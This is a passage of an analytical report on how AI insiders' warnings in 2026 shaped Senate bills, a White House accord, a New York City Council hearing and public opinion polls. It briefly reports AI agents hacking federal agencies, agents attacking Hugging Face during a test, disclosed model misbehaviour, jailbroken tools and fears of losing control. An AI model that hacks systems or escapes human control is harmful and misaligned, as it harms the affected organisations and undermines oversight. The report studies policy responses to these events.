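A different bill came from Thune, the Republican majority leader; Klobuchar, a Democrat; and Cruz, a Republican who had tried to stop states from regulating AI. In the boldest claim for Coxon's influence, The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that Coxon's posts had led the three to back the same legislation, which a decade of hearings and forums had failed to do.

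The dates make it very unlikely that Coxon's posts prompted the Senate's AI safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported early on September 10, about a day and a half after Coxon began posting, that senators from both parties might introduce the bill the following week. Senators rarely negotiate a complicated bill from scratch that quickly. Aides also told Roll Call that the bill built on legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had steered through a committee in the previous Congress.

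The posts could still have made the draft stronger. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Comparing this draft with one from August would show whether negotiators added the blocking power before or after Coxon resigned.

By the end of September the three senators had no agreement. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that no committee would act before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the short session after the election.

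Prospects were no better in the House, where Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, objected to overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. These obstacles had little to do with Coxon's credibility. A senator could believe everything he said about Anthropic and still think that China would gain most from a slowdown, or that California's law was better than the proposed replacement.

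Congress was also short of time. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Senator Rick Scott listed unfinished work such as the budget and asked whether anyone thought Congress would get AI done as well. Senator Mark Warner told the same reporters that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". The summer's attacks came close to being such a moment, but they did not produce a law.

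A few senators turned to unanimous consent, a faster way to pass a bill that any single senator can block. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to use it for a bill requiring a kill switch that the companies would control. He said in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election. A Republican objection stopped Warner's own AI safety bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

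### One insider among five witnesses

Hawley held another hearing on September 30, 2026, this time as chairman of a Homeland Security subcommittee. It examined the hacking by AI agents, which lawmakers could now investigate without relying on predictions. All four witnesses in 2024 had been insiders, but Roll Call identified only one of the five witnesses in 2026, Kokotajlo, as a former employee of a frontier developer. The others were two leaders of organisations that test AI models, a law professor, and an executive from Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems.

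The day before, Hawley had announced a bill that would make companies liable for recklessly designing an AI agent and users liable for recklessly deploying one. He compared agents to other products and said that if one crashed a hospital's emergency room, its makers should be responsible.

Paul Ohm, the law professor, wanted Congress to go further and adopt strict liability, under which a developer must pay for harm even if it was careful. He also warned that criminal hacking laws often require proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply to an AI agent.

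The choice between these two rules affects how much insiders would matter in court. To prove that a company was reckless, victims would usually need to show what its staff knew about the danger, and an engineer who had warned the managers would be an excellent witness. In the tobacco cases, the companies' internal papers and Jeffrey Wigand's testimony provided this evidence. Under strict liability, victims could win without proving what anyone at the company knew.

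Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, one of the testing organisations, recommended requiring developers to embed outside evaluators while building models and using them internally. He also wanted developers to preserve agents' written reasoning, as Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had urged before OpenAI fired them. Hawley had also invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

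### Twenty groups write to the Senate

A letter from campaign groups credits insiders more explicitly than Hawley and Blumenthal did. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter on September 16, with signatures from twenty organisations and five individuals. The signatories wrote that the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" together required a strong Senate response. They ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group.

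Their main demands were that the government set binding safety standards, that independent auditors examine advanced models whether or not the companies agree, and that states remain free to pass stricter laws. The last demand conflicted with the Senate draft and with a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would override state laws on AI development for three years. Depending on its wording, such a law might also remove some of the protection that SB 53 gives to insiders.

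The letter's signatories cited insiders as evidence of danger, but did not make whistleblower protection a condition of their support. The letter mentions it only near the end, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention."

Kokotajlo and Alexander Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, signed the letter, so it is partly a case of insiders citing insiders. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, also signed, but he had favoured regulation before Coxon resigned. Testimony from Coxon and others almost certainly affected when the groups wrote and how they argued, but several of the groups had wanted binding rules for years, and there is little sign that the testimony changed what they asked for.

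### A "morally binding" accord

President Trump rejected the warnings on social media on September 14. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, disagreed with the word "hoax" but thought industry should take the lead on regulation.

Trump began his post by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He was evidently reacting more to Dario Amodei and the other executives, who had spoken two days earlier, than to Coxon. The next day, Johnson said he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House.

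They met on September 29, and the executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers AI in general despite its name. The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and calls for "layers of controls and audits". Trump called it "morally binding". ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) describes the steps as voluntary and says the agreement largely lets the companies police themselves, as Johnson had recommended two weeks earlier.

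The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, 2027. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before anyone has set the standards the auditors should apply.

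A company that missed these deadlines would risk embarrassment but no fine under the accord itself. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to enforce it, though. Ohm told the Senate that the commission could use its power over unfair and deceptive practices against AI companies, and a company that advertised an independent audit it had never arranged might be deceiving its customers. But the commission would have to be willing to act against companies that had just signed an agreement with the president. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat at Hawley's hearing, said there was a growing understanding that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

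Insiders can't have persuaded Trump of the danger, since he kept denying it. The executives and the summer's attacks added to the political pressure that made a meeting with the industry attractive, and insiders may have too. The White House has not released the planning records that would show whether officials had discussed an accord before September 8. Even if they had not, the accord is closer to Amodei's essay of September 12 than to Coxon's posts, because Amodei had specifically asked for outside evaluators and agreed standards.

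### Ten hours at City Hall

The link to testimony is clearer in New York City. On September 25 Julie Menin, the speaker of the City Council, presented bills that would require AI systems sold in the city to pass an outside check and have a kill switch. People harmed by AI tools that had been "jailbroken", meaning that someone had bypassed their safeguards, could sue the companies that made them. Whistleblowers could receive part of any fine that followed their report. Menin told Gioino that cities should step in when the federal government fails to act, and pointed out that New York regulates even barber shops and nail salons.

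Menin had taken an interest in AI before Coxon spoke. In citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Julie Menin discusses AI governance and introduces Intro 926* (2024), she presented a bill on how city agencies use AI, citing a state report that had found gaps in their oversight. The New York City Council (2025) included that bill in a package the following year. The bill covered only the city's own tools, but between November 2025 and September 2026 she widened her aims to rules for every AI company selling in New York.

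On September 28, the New York City Council advertised a hearing as the first public testimony under oath by OpenAI and Anthropic "since recent incident reports". The hearing followed break-ins by AI agents at several federal agencies, according to Chen (2026), *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. Chen also quotes a statement Menin made before the hearing: "Whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI." This gives whistleblowers too much credit, because the two companies had announced several of the incidents themselves.

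Still, Menin asked Coxon to testify, invited other current and former employees to come forward, and sponsored the bill to pay whistleblowers. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to attend only after her office warned that it might subpoena them. Insiders probably sped up the package and shaped the hearing. They may even have led to the whistleblower bill, but confirming that would require knowing when Menin asked for a draft.

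All 51 council members sit on the Committee of the Whole, which had not met since 2022. According to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, the hearing on October 5 lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers. Kokotajlo and Turner were on the witness list with Coxon. None of the five chief executives the council invited was expected to come. Four companies sent policy staff or, in Anthropic's case, the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. SpaceXAI received a subpoena, but Menin's spokesperson did not expect it to send anyone.

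Coxon told the council that the companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", as quoted in Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). He said they followed the start-up habit of moving fast and fixing things later, which suited a photo-sharing app but not a technology this powerful. In his posts he had described what AI "could" do, but he now made the much stronger claim that it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs" on the current path. ABC News reports no new evidence for this claim and no date by which it should come true.

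Menin asked each representative for a numerical estimate of the risk of a catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". But Dwyer had also said that developers should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people will keep control of them. That standard is more useful than a percentage, because the council could have asked to see OpenAI's case for its latest model.

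The bills do little to address Coxon's warning. He feared systems that improve themselves inside a laboratory, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before the model behind them was on sale. A check on products sold in New York would come too late for either problem. It could also burden small companies whose software poses no such danger. *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), published by AlleyWatch, which covers New York start-ups, argues that a city permit system for every AI tool would hit small companies hardest. In early October the council was still considering the bills and had not adopted any.

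### Britain looks to the G20

On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants to use the position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

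Burnham's tipping point closely resembles the self-improving superintelligence in Coxon's posts, but Amodei had described much the same danger in September and Hinton had been warning about it since 2023, so it's unclear from the resemblance whose warning Burnham had in mind. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, so a British researcher with a warning like Coxon's still has to rely on the 1998 whistleblower law.

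## Has insider testimony changed public opinion?

Polls from 2026 give little sign that Jacob Coxon and other insiders changed people's minds about AI. Lawmakers who wanted to regulate AI that autumn could cite several polls, published within weeks of Coxon's posts, in which most Americans shared their worries. But when pollsters repeated questions they had asked earlier in the year, or asked very similar ones, the answers barely changed.

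### What people told pollsters in September

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* from September 13 to 15, starting five days after Coxon resigned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These add up to 63%, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. The margin of error was 2.2 points.

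In the same poll, about half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

People can believe that executives are sincere without trusting them. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed this. Asked to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of innovation, 81% chose safety, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

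YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same week as the insiders' warnings. On September 10 YouGov (2026) also asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". It is easier to call extinction realistic than to call it likely. Evan Hubinger, for example, who put the chance at just over 10%, would presumably call it realistic but not likely.

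Many people in Britain were also worried about AI before September. In an earlier survey of 1,287 UK adults, in December, YouGov found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned.

### How many people want a pause?

Estimates of support for halting AI development vary with the question. When *Politico* offered two choices, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

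Some of the people who told *Politico* they wanted a pause would probably have chosen a slowdown if that had been an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, reported as its main finding that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That position is closer to Dario Amodei's proposal than to the temporary ban Coxon thought might be necessary.

Other polls found much more support for stopping. On September 9 Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of voters agreed with the proposal from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to pause development until guardrails existed and to ban superintelligence. Almost a year before Coxon resigned, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, had found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause "until safety is proven". The gap between that result and *Politico*'s 48% does not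 show that Coxon's warning made a pause less popular, because the two polls asked different questions.

### Before and after Coxon's posts

The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% said more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53% did. That two-point fall could easily be chance, because the March poll of 1,397 people had a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026). Most of the rise in pessimism that this question measured had therefore happened by March. But the question is about daily life, and a person could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

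Polling on the pace of AI development is closer to Coxon's subject. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. In February, 63% had said it was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*.

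Even that apparent stability is uncertain. In Pew's poll 16% said they were not sure, whereas almost everyone in the September poll chose one of the three speeds. Without the unsure respondents, the share who said "too quickly" was 75% in February and about 65% in September. Opinion could have moved in either direction between the two polls.

Pollsters have been asking about extinction itself for longer. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 43% were concerned. A year later the figure was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Concern was rising again in 2025, when YouGov found more of it later in the year than in March.

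Between 2023 and September 2026, the change in concern about AI ending humanity depended heavily on politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Coxon appeared on both Fox News and CNN, so his interviews alone do not obviously explain the difference. President Trump's enthusiasm for AI may explain some of it, since liberals have reason to distrust a technology he promotes and conservatives have reason to defend it.

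| Question | Earlier result | September 2026 | Change | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? | 55%, Bloomberg on Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll | 53%, Quinnipiac University | Down 2 points | Good: same pollster and question |
| Is AI developing too quickly? | 63%, Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 64%, Labow | Up 1 point | Fair: different pollsters, and many more unsure in February |
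| Are you concerned about AI ending humanity? (liberals) | 42%, YouGov, 2023 | 61%, YouGov | Up 19 points | Same pollster, but three years apart |
| Are you concerned about AI ending humanity? (conservatives) | 45%, YouGov, 2023 | 44%, YouGov | Down 1 point | Same pollster, but three years apart |
| Should AI development pause? | Just under two-thirds, Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | 48%, The Express Tribune on *Politico*'s poll | None can be inferred | Poor: different questions |

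A poll's wording can affect its results more than anything in the news. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In June 2026, only 27% of registered voters told the magazine *The Argument* that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The fear is unlikely to have halved in eight months while other polls showed people growing more negative about AI. Differences in wording and in who was sampled probably explain most of the gap.

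### Did the concern last?

The later polls mostly measured general attitudes to AI and AI companies rather than the effect of insider testimony. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported on October 2 that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. Later that month, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that people were particularly concerned about privacy and trust, though half of Britons used AI every week.

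On November 13 YouGov asked Americans how trustworthy they considered the leaders of major AI companies. In September Quinnipiac had asked how much people trusted those leaders. A difference between the two results would not show that trust had changed, because people may answer a question about someone's character differently from a question about their own trust.

To find out whether September's fears lasted, a pollster would have to repeat one of September's questions. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would be a good choice because many people answered "very" and many answered "somewhat", so a repeat could show people becoming less worried without ceasing to worry. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare, and that even two of the best series, both from YouGov, get new data only twice a year. Those series could miss a scare that began in September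 and faded by November.

### Why the timing proves little

Public worry about AI was already growing before Coxon resigned, so even a ten-point jump in fear of extinction between August and late September would not by itself show that he had changed public opinion. Three weeks before his resignation, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) described worry that had grown over several years. Semafor reported on a Bentley University and Gallup survey in which nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Fear about work had grown even faster. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

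Other news in September also makes the effect of insider testimony hard to isolate. *Politico*'s pollster began work the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) mentions both Amodei's essay and Coxon's resignation as background to the results. By the time the Associated Press poll began, OpenAI had also disclosed its six cases of misbehaviour, and CARMA's analysis suggests that fear had become more common than excitement in news coverage.

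From September 9 to 11, Coxon's posts were circulating widely and Amodei had not yet published his essay. A pollster who asked the same question on September 7 and again on September 10 could rule out the essay as the cause of any change. YouGov asked its British question during this period, but a single poll cannot show a change. Even two polls could not separate the effect of Coxon's posts from that of the warnings by Hubinger and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

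### An experiment that could isolate the effect

Researchers could avoid these problems by deciding at random who hears what. One group would watch an insider's interview, a second would hear the same claims from an outsider, such as a professor with no ties to the industry, and a third would watch something unrelated to AI. The script and delivery should be the same in the first two groups, so that only the speaker's background differs. Everyone would then answer the same questions about AI immediately and again a few weeks later.

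The difference between the second and third groups would measure the effect of the claims themselves, and the difference between the first and second would measure the added effect of hearing them from an insider. For example, if 60% of the third group were worried about extinction, compared with 66% of those who heard the professor and 68% of those who heard the insider, the claims would have added six percentage points and the speaker's being an insider only two.

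Detecting an effect that small takes a very large sample. With answers near 50%, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real effect. A difference of five points needs about 1,570 people in each group, but a difference of two points needs about 9,800, or more than 29,000 for all three groups.

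Coxon would now be a poor choice for the interview, because many people in the third group would already have heard him. Researchers could instead use a little-known insider with a new claim, or an actor, provided they told participants the truth afterwards.

People in a study also watch what researchers show them, even if they might have changed the channel at home. To measure the effect of a real broadcast, researchers could invite a random half of a survey panel to watch it, then compare everyone they invited with everyone they did not. They would have to include the invited people who never watched, because those who choose to watch a programme about AI may already be more worried.

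News outlets can sometimes randomise when they publish a story. In an experiment that Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White published in 2017, 48 mostly small American outlets agreed to run stories on chosen policy subjects in one of two weeks, picked at random. Over the week, the stories increased the number of social media posts on those subjects by about 63% of a normal day's total. A broadcaster could randomise the date of a recorded interview with an AI insider in the same way, as long as the insider's warning was not urgent.

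### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Philip Ball and other critics fear that talk of extinction makes people care less about problems AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits.

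The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms to begin with. Quinnipiac found something similar after the September warnings, when 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

This is good evidence against the claim that an individual who hears about extinction stops worrying about bias or fraud. It is weaker evidence about Congress or a newspaper, where time and space are limited. A few headlines are also little exposure compared with the coverage of September 2026.

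Hoes and Gilardi varied the message but not the speaker, so their results do not show whether an insider alarms people more than another speaker would. The older experiments on credibility varied the speaker, but they dealt with subjects such as pollution and the courts. Combining the two approaches would require an experiment like the three-group one above.

### Worry and votes

People can believe that AI may kill everyone and still give priority to other issues when they vote. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll for *The Argument* of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from May 29 to June 3, 2026. Although 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters surveyed, did not name AI.

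"Don't care" in Jain's title may be too harsh. Someone might think extinction is likely but a long way off, or that no politician can prevent it. People may also tell a pollster that extinction is likely without believing it strongly enough to change how they act. This would be consistent with YouGov's October 2025 survey, in which 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

British priorities looked similar that summer. When the Office for National Statistics asked adults in June about important issues facing the country, the most common answers were the cost of living (88%), the health service (78%) and the economy (70%).

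Both surveys came before Coxon's posts, so they can't show whether he made AI a more important issue to voters. Asking *The Argument*'s question again would be an easy way to find out. If the 6% had doubled while the 27% stayed the same, insiders could have changed politics without persuading more people that AI is dangerous.

Voters worried about AI may also have no party they trust to handle it. In the September poll for the Associated Press, 39% said they trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of people who identify with a party thought their own side was better on AI. About eight in ten Americans wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, but a voter has little reason to switch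 parties over an issue on which neither seems better. AI was prominent in several major races before the November election because of the data centres that run it, but voters can oppose a data centre without having any opinion about extinction.
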